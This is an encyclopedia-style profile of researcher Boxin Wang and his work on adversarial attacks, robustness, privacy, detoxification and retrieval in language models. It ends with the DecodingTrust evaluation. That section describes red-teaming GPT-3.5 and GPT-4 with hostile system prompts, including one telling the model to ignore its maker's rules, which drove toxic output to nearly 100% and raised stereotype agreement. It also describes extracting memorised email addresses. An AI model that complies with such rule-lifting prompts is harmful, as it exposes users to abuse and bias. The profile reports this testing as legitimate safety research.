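# Boxin Wang: research on trustworthy language models at Illinois and NVIDIA

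## Doctoral research on attacks, robustness and privacy, 2019 to 2023

Boxin Wang is a machine learning researcher who studies language models, systems that learn to predict and write text. He earned his doctorate in computer science at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, then went to work on language models at the chip company NVIDIA. Most of his early papers study whether models stay accurate, private, fair and harmless under attack or in unfamiliar conditions, a field called trustworthy machine learning. He was a lead author of his best-known work, DecodingTrust, a 2023 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

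Wang's first papers date from 2019. As a doctoral student he spent a summer at Microsoft, where he worked on a training method called InfoBERT, and he later did part of a privacy study as an intern at Google. His dissertation, *Towards trustworthy large language models*, is dated 15 November 2023. His adviser, Bo Li, chaired the committee, and the other members were Heng Ji, ChengXiang Zhai and Bryan Catanzaro of NVIDIA. By then Wang had written papers on toxic text and on retrieval with Catanzaro's colleagues. There is little first-hand evidence about his move to NVIDIA. *Nemotron-Cascade*, a page by Wang, Lee and colleagues on the company's research site about a reasoning-model project, lists him as one of ten equal technical contributors. His profile on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Boxin Wang*, shows him as a member of the NVIDIA organization. Neither page gives a job title or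 a joining date. He is not the deep learning algorithm engineer profiled in *Boxiang Wang* on NVIDIA's developer site.

Li was Wang's most important collaborator in this period. Her page in the university's research directory, Illinois Experts' *Bo Li*, lists her as an associate professor of computing and of electrical and computer engineering, with adversarial machine learning among her main topics. Dawn Song, a computer security researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, co-authored Wang's two 2019 papers on data valuation. Chulin Xie became a co-author in 2022, on a preprint about fairness in federated learning, according to dblp's bibliography page *Boxin Wang*. Song and Xie both later worked on DecodingTrust.

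### How language models learn and how inputs mislead them

A language model's training starts with pretraining, which adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) on a very large body of text until it predicts hidden or upcoming words well. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on examples of one task, such as film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative". Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on written requests paired with good answers, so that the model learns to follow requests in general. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Chat models such as GPT-4 went through all these stages. The models in Wang's early work on attacks, mainly Google's BERT and its successor RoBERTa, had only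 pretraining and fine-tuning.

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would still read it the same way. For example, someone might change "foolish" to "fo01ish" in a film review. Researchers report both a model's robust accuracy, the share of adversarial examples it answers correctly, and its benign accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs it answers correctly. Many of the tests below use natural language inference, in which the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

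### Data valuation and attacks on text

The two papers with Song, *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* and *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, are about measuring the value of single records in a training set. Ruoxi Jia was the first author of both and Wang the third. In game theory, the Shapley value is used to divide a group's winnings among its members. Applying it to data involves adding a record to every possible subset of the other records, measuring how much the trained model improves each time, and averaging the improvements, with equal weight for each subset size. Both titles include the word "efficient" because the number of subsets doubles with every extra record, which makes a direct calculation impractical for a data set of realistic size.

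From December 2019 Wang led his own papers, which were about attacks. An attacker can fool an image classifier by shifting every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the model's error, but text can't be shifted slightly because words are discrete. *T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2020) gets around this with an autoencoder, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers and rebuilds the sentence from them. The method searches for a small change to these numbers that makes the target model err, then uses a decoder that follows the sentence's grammatical tree to turn the result back into text. It can alter single words or whole sentences, and the attacker can choose which wrong answer the model should give. In tests on sentiment analysis and question answering, the altered texts often fooled models other than the one attacked, so an attacker can succeed without access to the target's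 inner workings.

Two years later, *SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) restricted the search to replacements from a few defined sets: plausible typing errors, related words from a dictionary-like database such as WordNet, words that BERT represents in similar ways, or a mixture of these. The paper reports high success rates in English and Chinese, including against DeBERTa-v2, a stronger model than BERT, and against models with defensive training. Both papers also report tests with human readers, whose answers were hardly affected by the changes.

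### InfoBERT

The usual defense at the time was adversarial training, which means generating attacks during training and teaching the model to answer them correctly. It is slow, and it helps less against kinds of attack that the trainers did not foresee. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, proposed to change what the model keeps from a sentence. Their tool is mutual information, written I(A;B), which measures how far knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Fine-tuning with InfoBERT aims to

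maximize I(Y;T) − nβ Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Tᵢ) + α Σⱼ I(Aⱼ;Z).

X₁ to Xₙ are the words of the sentence. T₁ to Tₙ are the lists of numbers that represent those words in the model's first layer, and T is all of these lists together. Y is the correct answer, Z represents the whole sentence, and the Aⱼ are selected word representations. The constants α and β weight the two added terms.

The first term, I(Y;T), corresponds to ordinary fine-tuning. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large model, but raising a standard lower bound on it is equivalent to lowering the usual prediction error.

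The second term, the information bottleneck regularizer, penalizes how much each word's representation retains about the exact word. A model that stores less incidental detail should be less disturbed by a word swap. The original form of this idea penalizes I(X;T) for the whole sentence at once, which takes too much computation with the 1,024 numbers per word in the larger BERT. InfoBERT instead penalizes word by word and proves that this version is a lower bound on the original objective. It also proves that the gap between performance on benign and adversarial text has an upper bound that falls as the word-level information falls. This supports the direction of the method but does not certify any particular level of robustness, because the bound contains a constant that training does not reduce and factors that grow with the number of possible representations.

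The third term, the anchored feature regularizer, uses only selected words. To select them, the procedure ranks each word by how strongly a small change in its representation would raise the model's error. The highest-ranked words are easy targets for an attacker, and the lowest-ranked are mostly punctuation and words like "the", which carry little information. So for inference tasks, the procedure keeps the words between the 50th and 90th percentiles and trains the model to raise the mutual information between them and the sentence representation Z. In a sentence pair about two women playing cards beside a pile of poker chips, the selected words included "two", "playing" and "poker".

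On ANLI, a set of inference questions that people wrote to fool models, InfoBERT raised RoBERTa's robust accuracy from 33.2% to 36.2% when training used only ordinary data. Random guessing among the three answers gives about 33%. When the training data also included adversarial questions, InfoBERT raised accuracy from 53.7% to 57.3%, or to 58.3% when combined with adversarial training, compared with 57.1% for the best rival method. BERT's accuracy rose from 26.5% to 27.7% with the bottleneck term alone, to 28.0% with the anchored-feature term alone and to 29.2% with both. Accuracy on benign data hardly changed, and training took a third to a half less time than with FreeLB, an adversarial training method.

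The gains were much larger against TextFooler, an automatic attack that replaces words with near-synonyms. On one set of altered questions, plain BERT scored 0.0% and InfoBERT 36.7%. But that set came from running TextFooler against plain BERT, so any model with different training starts at an advantage on it. On the set built against RoBERTa, InfoBERT raised BERT's score only from 44.9% to 45.4%. The smaller gains probably better reflect what the method adds.

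### Adversarial GLUE

By 2021 researchers were testing each defense against its own choice of attacks, which made the defenses hard to compare. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built a common test, AdvGLUE. GLUE is a standard collection of English comprehension tasks, and AdvGLUE contains adversarial versions of five of them: one on the sentiment of film reviews, one on whether two questions mean the same thing, and three on inference. The team used 14 attack methods. Some change words, some restructure a sentence or add irrelevant material (a random web link, or "and true is true" repeated five times), and some use examples that people wrote. T3 was one of the automatic methods.

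The researchers then filtered the automatic attacks in two stages. Each attack targeted BERT, RoBERTa or a group of RoBERTa models, and they kept it only if it also fooled the other two. They also dropped word-level examples that changed more than 15% of the words. In the second stage, crowd workers who had scored at least 85% on practice questions labeled the remaining examples, five workers to each. The researchers kept an example only if at least four workers agreed and their answer matched the original label.

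The human check matters because an attack can appear to succeed by changing a sentence's meaning. InfoBERT had already noted a case in its own data. The first sentence has two girls kneeling on the ground, and TextFooler changed the second from "Two girls stand around the vending machines" to "Two girls position around the vending machinery". This removes the contradiction between kneeling and standing, so a model that stops reporting one is correct. Including such items in a test makes models look weaker than they are.

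Only about a tenth of the automatic examples survived filtering. On the sentiment task, T3 fooled the attacked models 97.69% of the time before filtering and 10.45% after. Wang and colleagues call around 90% of the examples invalid or ambiguous, but this overstates how many human readers rejected. By their own breakdown, the mechanical filter removed 60 to 80% of examples, many of them only because they did not fool a second model. Of those that reached the crowd workers, 30 to 40% failed because the workers did not agree on a label, and another 20 to 30% because the label had changed. So human readers rejected at least half of the examples that had passed the mechanical filter, which is a serious problem for a field that had been scoring defenses on unchecked attacks. It is also a reason for caution about the favorable reader studies in the attack papers, including Wang's own.

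The finished test set has 4,978 examples. The table gives average scores, in percent, on the original and adversarial tasks. All models are the large versions.

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.76 | 33.68 |
| ELECTRA | 93.16 | 41.69 |
| RoBERTa | 91.44 | 50.21 |
| T5 | 90.39 | 56.82 |
| ALBERT | 91.87 | 59.22 |
| DeBERTa | 92.67 | 60.86 |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 92.28 | 50.47 |
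| RoBERTa with SMART | 92.62 | 53.71 |
| RoBERTa with InfoBERT | 89.06 | 46.04 |

ELECTRA scored highest on the ordinary tasks but lost more than 51 points on the adversarial versions, so benign accuracy was a poor predictor of robustness. The human-written examples were the hardest. DeBERTa, the strongest model overall, answered 22.80% of the ANLI questions correctly. Adversarial training helped little. SMART raised RoBERTa's score by 3.5 points, and FreeLB raised it by almost nothing.

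InfoBERT did worse than undefended RoBERTa on both the adversarial and the ordinary tasks, as the authors, five of whom had also worked on InfoBERT, acknowledge. InfoBERT's design targets word substitution, but on every type of word-substitution attack it scored within about 1.5 points of plain RoBERTa, mostly below it. It scored ten points lower than RoBERTa against distracting additions. The improvements that the team had found on its 2020 test sets did not carry over to this broader and cleaner test.

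All these scores come from models from 2018 to 2020 that were fine-tuned for one task at a time, so they don't show how well a current chat model would do on the same questions. Greater capability did not immediately solve the wider problem. Wang reports in his dissertation that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced biased outputs and potentially leaked private data. The lesson about human checking applies to any robustness score based on automatic attacks, whatever the model.

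### Privacy: DataLens and federated learning

The other strand of the doctorate concerned what a trained model gives away about its data. An attacker can sometimes work out whether a particular person's record was in the training set, and if the set comes from a study of heart disease, that alone reveals something private. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a trained model or released data set reveals. A randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record and for any set S of possible outputs,

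Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

With a small ε and a tiny δ, the output looks nearly the same whether or not a given record is included. This requires adding random noise, which makes the result less useful.

*DataLens* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) applied this to synthetic images. Wang, Fan Wu and Yunhui Long contributed equally to the paper. The aim was to build a generator whose images anyone could use to train other models, without exposing the real photographs behind them. *DataLens* divides the private images among many "teacher" networks, with no overlap, and each teacher learns to tell real images from artificial ones. A "student" network produces the artificial images without ever having access to the real ones. For each artificial image, every teacher computes a gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how each pixel value should change to make the image look more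 real.

Passing on the full gradients would lose too much privacy, since an image has thousands of pixel values and each needs its own protection. Each teacher therefore compresses its gradient by keeping only the k largest entries, limiting their size and scaling them to lie between −1 and 1. It then replaces each entry g by +1 with probability (1 + g)/2 and by −1 otherwise, which gives g on average. The result is k votes, each for making one pixel value larger or smaller. The procedure adds up the votes of all N teachers and adds Gaussian noise of variance σ². It passes a direction on to the student only if the noisy total exceeds a set fraction of N, which filters out directions on which few teachers agree.

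The proof of privacy is short. One person's image affects one teacher. In the worst case that teacher reverses all k votes, and each reversal shifts one total by 2, so the vector of totals moves by at most √(4k) = 2√k. A known theorem about Gaussian noise then gives, for a round of voting,

ε = 2kλ/σ² + log(1/δ)/(λ − 1),

where λ is any number above 1, which the analyst picks to make the bound as tight as possible. The cost of privacy thus grows with k, not with the size of the image. Since training takes many rounds and their costs add up, a small k pays off repeatedly. The drawback is that heavy compression throws information away and can slow learning. Wang and colleagues analyze this trade-off mathematically, though for a simplified model of training and not for the full contest between student and teachers, which they considered too hard to treat directly. They judged the images by the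 accuracy on real data of classifiers trained on the artificial ones, and report better results than earlier private generators on four image collections, among them handwritten digits and celebrity faces. Realistic appearance was not the main goal. Newer image models may well produce better pictures, but the privacy proof holds whatever network fills the student's role.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can Public Large Language Models Help Private Cross-device Federated Learning?*, studied whether public text, and a large model trained on it, could improve small language models trained privately on users' phones. In federated learning, a central server sends a model to many users' devices, and each device trains it on its own data and returns only the updates. The privacy protection covered a user's entire data, a stricter standard than covering one record. Phone models are small,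 usually under 10 million parameters, and the noise added for privacy greatly reduces their accuracy. The researchers used posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow in place of private messages, and a collection of news-like web pages as the public text. They measured how often the small model correctly predicted the next token (a word or piece of a word).

Pretraining on the public text before the private training raised accuracy from 20.48% to 27.27% at ε = 1.77, and from 24.45% to 30.13% at ε = 18.71. Leaving δ aside, one user's data can make an outcome at most about six times as likely at the first setting, but more than a hundred million times as likely at the second, so only the first gives a meaningful formal guarantee. The pretrained model scored 16.94% before any private training, so part of the gain needed no private data. The guarantee covers only the private posts, not anyone's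 words in the public text.

Pretraining on the whole public collection took more than a week on one graphics processor, and the rest of the study looks for ways to reduce that time. The first was distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the probabilities that a large one assigns to possible next tokens. With LaMDA, a Google model of 2 billion parameters, as the teacher, pretraining on 1% of the public text took about a day and matched or beat pretraining on all of it without a teacher. Wang and colleagues then selected public passages to which both the large public model and a small model trained on the private data assign high probability, reasoning that such passages are well written and resemble what users write. With this selection, 0.08% of the public text did about as well as all of it, and pretraining took a few hours.

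## First work with NVIDIA researchers: toxic text and retrieval, 2022 to 2023

Wang began working on much larger models as an intern at NVIDIA while he was still a doctoral student. His closest collaborator there was Wei Ping, who submitted the first version of their paper on toxic text on 8 February 2022. Two other co-authors, Mohammad Shoeybi and Bryan Catanzaro, had helped to develop Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's software for training large language models, and Megatron-Turing, a model with 530 billion parameters. Training that model further takes 280 graphics processors just to hold the calculations in memory. The toxicity paper and a first study of retrieval both list Wang at Illinois, with a note that he did the work as an NVIDIA intern. He included both in his dissertation. A third paper, *InstructRetro*, a preprint of October 2023, lists him at NVIDIA. Li is a co-author of all three.

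### How researchers measure toxic text

Language models learn from web pages, some of them abusive, and can continue a harmless sentence with an insult. A standard test for this uses RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings. The model continues each opening 25 times, adding up to 20 tokens each time. Perspective API, an online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, then scores the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1.

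Researchers report two measures of toxicity. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a model's tries at a prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one try scores 0.5 or more. Suppose a model makes three tries at each of two prompts, scoring 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 on the first and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on the second. The expected maximum toxicity is the average of 0.7 and 0.3, which is 0.5, while the average of all six scores is 0.27. The toxicity probability is 50%, because one of the two prompts has a try that scores at least 0.5.

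Both measures therefore describe a model's worst output and rise with the number of continuations sampled. If each continuation had an independent 3% chance of being toxic, 25 continuations would give a toxicity probability of 53%. DecodingTrust's toxicity tests use the same two measures.

### Training a model on its own filtered text

By 2022, developers could make a language model less toxic by steering it as it wrote, which was slow, or by filtering the pretraining text and starting again, which took a lot of computation. They could also train an existing model a little further on nontoxic text. In *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022) improved on this last approach by having the model write the nontoxic text itself, a method they called SGEAT.

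In the most effective version, the model first writes documents without any prompt. The researchers take the least toxic ones, cut each in half and use the first halves as prompts for new text, since a harmless beginning usually leads to a harmless continuation. The model writes 100,000 documents in total, of up to 1,000 tokens each. The researchers score them with Perspective API, discard the more toxic half and fine-tune the model on the remaining 50,000 in three passes.

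The main competing method, DAPT, used 150,000 web documents, the least toxic 2% of a much larger collection. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, DAPT reduced toxicity probability from 59% to 43%, and SGEAT reduced it to 37% with a third as many documents. Wang and colleagues think that a model's own text works better because it resembles what the model is already likely to produce, so training on it affects those likely outputs. Variety in the training text also seems to help. Toxicity probability was 38% after training on text generated without a prompt, compared with 43% for text generated from a single hand-made prompt.

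The table shows results before and after SGEAT for all five model sizes. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in unseen text, so lower is better. At a perplexity of 10, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Accuracy is the average over nine tests of comprehension and common sense.

| Parameters | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Accuracy |
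|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 57% → 30% | 17.76 → 19.55 | 46.7% → 46.3% |
| 357 million | 58% → 36% | 13.18 → 14.39 | 50.0% → 49.3% |
| 1.3 billion | 59% → 37% | 10.18 → 11.19 | 54.3% → 54.4% |
| 8.3 billion | 59% → 38% | 7.86 → 8.91 | 60.0% → 59.1% |
| 530 billion | 59% → 43% | 6.27 → 7.86 | 64.6% → 62.6% |

Before treatment, the largest model was about as toxic as the smallest. All five had been trained on the same text, and Wang and colleagues conclude that toxicity comes from the training data, not from size. But the large models were harder to make less toxic. Two more rounds of training lowered the 530-billion-parameter model's toxicity probability to 39%, but its accuracy fell to 58.8%, below that of the untreated 8.3-billion-parameter model. Freezing the original parameters and training only small added layers, called adapters, worked better, with a toxicity probability of 41%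 and an accuracy of 63.3%.

A competing method, DExperts, cut toxicity much further. It uses two extra models, one trained on clean text and one on toxic text, to adjust each word choice. It lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter model's toxicity to 18%, but perplexity nearly doubled and accuracy fell to 46.2%, both worse than for an untreated model a tenth of its size. Combining SGEAT with a simple filter lowered toxicity to 21% with no further loss of quality. The filter allows up to four attempts at each continuation and stops at the first harmless one, so writing could take four times as long. None of these methods made the models safe with hostile input. After SGEAT alone, the 1.3-billion-parameter model still produced toxic text at least once for 77% of toxic prompts.

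Researchers still use model-written text to make language models less toxic. *UniDetox* (2025) reports that text derived from GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, also reduced toxicity in three models from other developers.

### Objections to automatic toxicity scores

The SGEAT experiments used Perspective API both to select the training text and to score the result. If the service wrongly treats some kind of sentence as toxic, the training steers the model away from it and the test counts this as an improvement. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service and describes this circularity as a general problem in language model research.

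They also object to the scores themselves. The service rates a short text without information about who wrote it, who it was written to or what it replied to. In Jigsaw's own early tests, it rated "I am a gay man" as toxic, and other researchers found that it misses hate speech that depends on background knowledge. A score of 0.5 also has no clear meaning. Jigsaw adjusted the scale using a collection that was half toxic, unlike any real body of text, so the score doesn't indicate how severe a comment is or how many readers would object to it.

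Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the service was biased, and they checked its scores against human judgment. They had 187 crowd workers rate 5,700 continuations from 19 models, and the models' average human ratings correlated at 0.97 with the automatic ones. This is good evidence that the service ranked the models correctly overall. However, for each prompt the workers saw only the continuation that the service had rated most toxic, so they had little chance to find toxic text that it had missed. The researchers also looked for side effects on minority groups. After SGEAT, perplexity on sentences about Hispanic people rose by 1.6, compared with 1.2 or 1.3 for the other three ethnic groups in the test. The difference is small, but the model had already been worst at sentences about Hispanic people.

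Jigsaw also retrained the service occasionally without numbering the versions. For this reason, *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) warns against comparing studies directly. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the number of RealToxicityPrompts prompts labeled toxic fell by 49% when researchers rescored them with a later version. Wang and colleagues did report that they obtained their scores before May 2022. Nobody will be able to repeat the measurements after the service closes on 31 December 2026, the date given in Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

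### Retro: looking up passages while writing

A standard language model holds all its knowledge in its parameters, so it has to be large, is hard to update, and often gets facts wrong. A retrieval-augmented model looks up passages in a text database and uses them when it writes. Retro, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2022, does this from the start of pretraining. DeepMind had shown that Retro predicts text better than a standard model, but not whether it writes better or does better on most other tasks. To find out, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Retro for *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, because DeepMind had released neither code nor models.

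Wang and colleagues cut their training text of 330 billion tokens into 5.3 billion chunks of 64 tokens. BERT converts each chunk into a list of numbers, and the database stores the chunk under that list. Retro also divides its own text into chunks, and after each one it finds the two stored chunks with the most similar numbers. A small encoder network processes these two chunks, and the main network, the decoder, uses the result through additional layers while it writes the next chunk. The search uses the previous chunk because searching with the current one would reveal words that the model is supposed to predict. Retro needs a full chunk to search with, so they add blank tokens to the left of any prompt shorter than 64 tokens until it fills one.

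The researchers compared Retro with standard GPT-style models that had the same decoder design, training text and number of training steps. The Retro models ranged from 148 million to 9.5 billion parameters. Retro's database was the training text itself, so it had no extra information, but its pretraining took about 25% more computing time.

Retro produced repetitive text less often than GPT. At the second-largest size, 0.96% of Retro's texts contained repetitive phrases, compared with 1.44% of GPT's, and the average reduction across all sizes was 21%. Human readers rated the two models almost equally for fluency and relevance.

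The gain in factual accuracy depended on how the models selected each token. When they always took the most likely token, 37.4% of the names and similar details in Retro's answers to factual prompts had no support in the reference text, compared with 39.9% for GPT. When they sampled at random from the likely tokens, as chat systems commonly do, the figures were 52.1% and 52.4%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, Retro chose the right answer 24.8% of the time and GPT 23.4%. Wang and colleagues call the factual gains moderate, but the gain for sampled text was closer to negligible.

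Retrieval at first raised toxicity probability slightly, from 37% for GPT to 39–40% for Retro, because a toxic prompt tends to retrieve toxic passages. With Wikipedia as the database, Retro's toxicity probability fell to 35%. Retro's reputation for lower toxicity therefore depends on the choice of database. The 37% for GPT is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, which reported 59% for apparently the same model, with identical perplexity and average accuracy. The difference is as large as the whole effect of SGEAT on that model. Its cause has not been established, though retraining of Perspective API may have contributed.

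On the nine general tests, Retro's average accuracy was less than one percentage point above GPT's at every size. The gains were clearest on factual questions. The researchers fine-tuned the models on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and counted the answers that exactly matched a reference. GPT scored 36.1% without retrieval and 50.9% with retrieved passages in its prompt. Retro, which receives its passages through the encoder, scored only 40.9%. A variant called Retro++, which also puts the best passage directly in the decoder's input, scored 54.1%. Adding that passage to the decoder's input therefore raised Retro's score by about 13 points, while pretraining with retrieval gave Retro++ an advantage of about 3 points over an ordinary GPT with passages in its prompt.

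### InstructRetro

*InstructRetro* (2023), which appeared at ICML in 2024, produced the same surprise on a larger scale. Wang, Ping and colleagues started from a GPT model with 43 billion parameters, already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. They added an encoder and connecting layers, which brought the total to 48 billion parameters, and trained the whole model on another 100 billion tokens while it retrieved from a database of 1.2 trillion. They called it the largest language model pretrained with retrieval. Because they started from a finished model, the whole process took only 2.58% more computing time than training the GPT model on the same amount of text. For a fair comparison, they also trained the original GPT on the additional 100 billion tokens without retrieval.

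The researchers then instruction-tuned both models on 128,000 examples, including public dialogues, explanations and model-written requests. These examples lacked suitable passages, so the researchers switched off the encoder at this stage and trained only the decoder.

In the tests, both models received the relevant passages in their prompts and had no training on the specific tasks. InstructRetro's scores were on average 7% higher in relative terms than its GPT counterpart's on eight sets of questions with short answers, and 10% higher on four sets with longer answers, drawn from sources such as car manuals and IT support documents. On Natural Questions, for example, InstructRetro scored 38.9% and GPT 37.0%. On TriviaQA they were nearly equal, at 78.3% and 78.1%. The average gain on three summarization tasks was 16%, mostly because of a 39% gain on a set of government reports. The gains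 on the other two were 5% and 4%. In a general chat test scored out of ten, InstructRetro averaged 6.70 and GPT 6.44, although InstructRetro was worse at coding.

The researchers then removed the encoder, leaving an ordinary 43-billion-parameter model that did just as well. Its score on Natural Questions was 38.9% without the encoder and 38.6% with it, and the average gain on short answers was 7% without and 6% with. The figures above are for the version without an encoder. Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining with retrieval had trained the decoder to make better use of passages in its prompt. The extra training text can't explain the gain, since the GPT model was trained on it too. The test doesn't prove that encoders are useless, because it was somewhat unfavorable to the encoder, which had been off during instruction tuning. But it does mean that a developer can get the benefit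 with an ordinary model by putting passages in the prompt, as Wang and NVIDIA colleagues later did in RankRAG.

Giving much stronger models the right documents still helps, but it does not guarantee a faithful answer. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) tested whether models keep to a requested perspective. With ideal documents, GPT-5's faithfulness score on the simplest questions rose from 33 to 68 out of 100.

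## DecodingTrust and its honors, 2023 to 2024

Wang's earlier studies each tested one kind of failure, mostly in models that few people outside research used. By 2023 companies were proposing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for work in healthcare and finance, where mistakes can cause serious harm. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested both models for many kinds of failure. The paper has 19 authors, from Illinois, Stanford, Berkeley, the Center for AI Safety, Microsoft and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Wang is listed first among the seven lead authors. He and Li were the corresponding authors and were responsible for maintaining the test data.

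OpenAI kept updating its models, so the team used two fixed versions, the GPT-3.5 of 1 March 2023 and the GPT-4 of 14 March 2023. They examined eight perspectives on trustworthiness. Four of these, toxicity, stereotype bias, privacy and adversarial robustness, continued or were close to Wang's earlier subjects. Out-of-distribution robustness covers how a model handles text in unfamiliar styles and questions about events after its training, and robustness to adversarial demonstrations covers how it handles misleading worked examples in the prompt. Machine ethics covers whether a model can tell wrong acts from acceptable ones, and fairness covers whether its predictions about people depend on sex, race or age.

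For most perspectives, the team ran a standard test and then repeated it under hostile conditions. Many of these conditions used the system prompt, which is the instruction, usually set by a developer, that defines a chat model's role before the user writes. For example, the team might replace the usual instruction to be a helpful assistant with one to ignore the rules set by the model's maker.

### Toxicity and stereotypes

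The toxicity test used 1,200 nontoxic and 1,200 toxic sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives the toxicity probability over 25 continuations. GPT-3 is an older OpenAI model without instruction tuning or RLHF.

| Model | System prompt | Nontoxic openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | none | 31% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | ordinary | 1.2% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | ordinary | 0.3% | 31% |
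| GPT-3.5 | hostile | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-4 | hostile | 100% | 100% |

OpenAI's later training had thus removed nearly all toxicity from ordinary use, but the models could still produce it on request. The hostile prompt openly asked for rude and disrespectful language, and the user's message repeated the request. The 100% figure therefore measures how readily GPT-4 complied, and is little guide to the risk that an ordinary user will encounter abuse. It matters to anyone running a service where a stranger could change or add to the system prompt.

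The team also wrote 33 other system prompts, which used role-play, word games or answers written as computer code. Direct instructions worked best on average, and the three most effective prompts all told the model to add swear words. Wang and colleagues suspect the more elaborate prompts were harder for the models to follow.

To test for stereotypes, the researchers wrote 1,152 statements by combining 16 topics, three wordings of each and 24 groups of people. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether they agreed with each statement, repeating the question 25 times. With an ordinary system prompt, both models agreed about 1% of the time. When the system prompt only lifted the content rules, agreement rose to 2% for GPT-3.5 and 7% for GPT-4. When it also told the model to be biased against the group, agreement reached 36% for GPT-3.5 and 60% for GPT-4.

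DecodingTrust included half of the 24 groups for contrast, because the chosen stereotypes are not usually applied to them. Both models showed about as much bias against these groups as against the others. This suggests that the hostile prompt made the models agree on command more than it exposed prejudices learned in training. Some statements were also ambiguous. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4 agreed 35% of the time that "Men have HIV", which is false of men in general but true of some men.

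### Altered and unfamiliar text

The researchers next gave both models AdvGLUE, the adversarial test from Wang's doctorate. The models received only a description of each task, with no training on it. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 averaged 78.18%, which was 8.97 points below its score on unaltered questions. GPT-3.5 averaged 67.37%, a drop of 11.77 points, and the best earlier model on the public leaderboard averaged 65.77%, a drop of 26.89 points.

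Adding each drop back to the adversarial score should give the benign accuracy. This gives 92.66% for the earlier model (65.77 + 26.89) and 79.14% for GPT-3.5 (67.37 + 11.77). For GPT-4 it gives 87.15%, but the paper's scores on the separate tasks average 87.61%, so the true drop is 9.43 points. The printed 8.97 matches the drop for a different wording of the prompt and seems to be a copying error.

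| Model | Benign accuracy | AdvGLUE | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier best model | 92.66 | 65.77 | 26.89 |
| GPT-4 | 87.61 | 78.18 | 9.43 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.14 | 67.37 | 11.77 |

The earlier model was the best of the three on ordinary questions and the worst on altered ones. GPT-3.5 scored only 1.60 points higher than it on AdvGLUE, but its drop from ordinary to altered questions was 15.12 points smaller. The other 13.52 points come from GPT-3.5's lower score on ordinary questions, so the size of the drop is a poor measure for comparing models that start at different levels. GPT-4's advantage is better supported, since it had both the highest adversarial score and the smallest drop. But the attacks in AdvGLUE were built to fool BERT and RoBERTa, which may have made the test easier for other types of models. Warning the models in the system prompt that the text might have been altered made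 almost no difference to GPT-4 and lowered GPT-3.5's score to 64.06%.

The team built AdvGLUE++ as a harder test. They ran five word-level attacks, including Wang's SemAttack, against Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna, three open models that generate text the same way GPT-4 does. They then gave the altered texts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The texts made against Alpaca lowered accuracy the most, to 55.64% for GPT-4 and 49.23% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 again answered more questions correctly but fell further from its benign accuracy (31.97 points, compared with 29.91 for GPT-3.5).

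Mislabeled examples may account for some of this fall. The main account of AdvGLUE++ mentions no check by human readers like the one for AdvGLUE, which removed examples whose correct answer had changed. The results on one task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, look suspicious. Guessing would score about 50%, but on the Alpaca texts GPT-4 scored 23.14% and GPT-3.5 24.62%. Either the attacks misled two models of different ability almost equally, or many of the word changes made the questions differ in meaning and the models were right.

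Unfamiliar styles lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy much more than GPT-4's. DecodingTrust used a program to rewrite 872 sentences from film reviews in the style of tweets, Shakespeare, the Bible or Romantic poetry, and asked both models whether each was positive or negative. On the original sentences, GPT-3.5 scored 88.65% and GPT-4 94.38%. On a free Shakespearean version, they scored 64.56% and 83.14%. On a version that kept closer to the original meaning, they scored 80.05% and 89.11%, so part of the drop probably comes from sentences whose meaning the free rewriting made unclear.

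The team also asked 263 multiple-choice questions about news from early 2023, after the models' training data ended. The best response was usually to decline. GPT-4 declined 73% of the time and GPT-3.5 declined 36% of the time. When GPT-4 answered, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 91% for news from 2020.

### Privacy

The first privacy tests checked whether the models had memorized personal information from their training data. The researchers guessed that this data included a public collection of emails from Enron, a failed energy company, and tried to recover about 3,300 people's email addresses. When given the 200 tokens that came before an address in the original email, GPT-3.5 completed the address correctly 5.23% of the time and GPT-4 3.19%.

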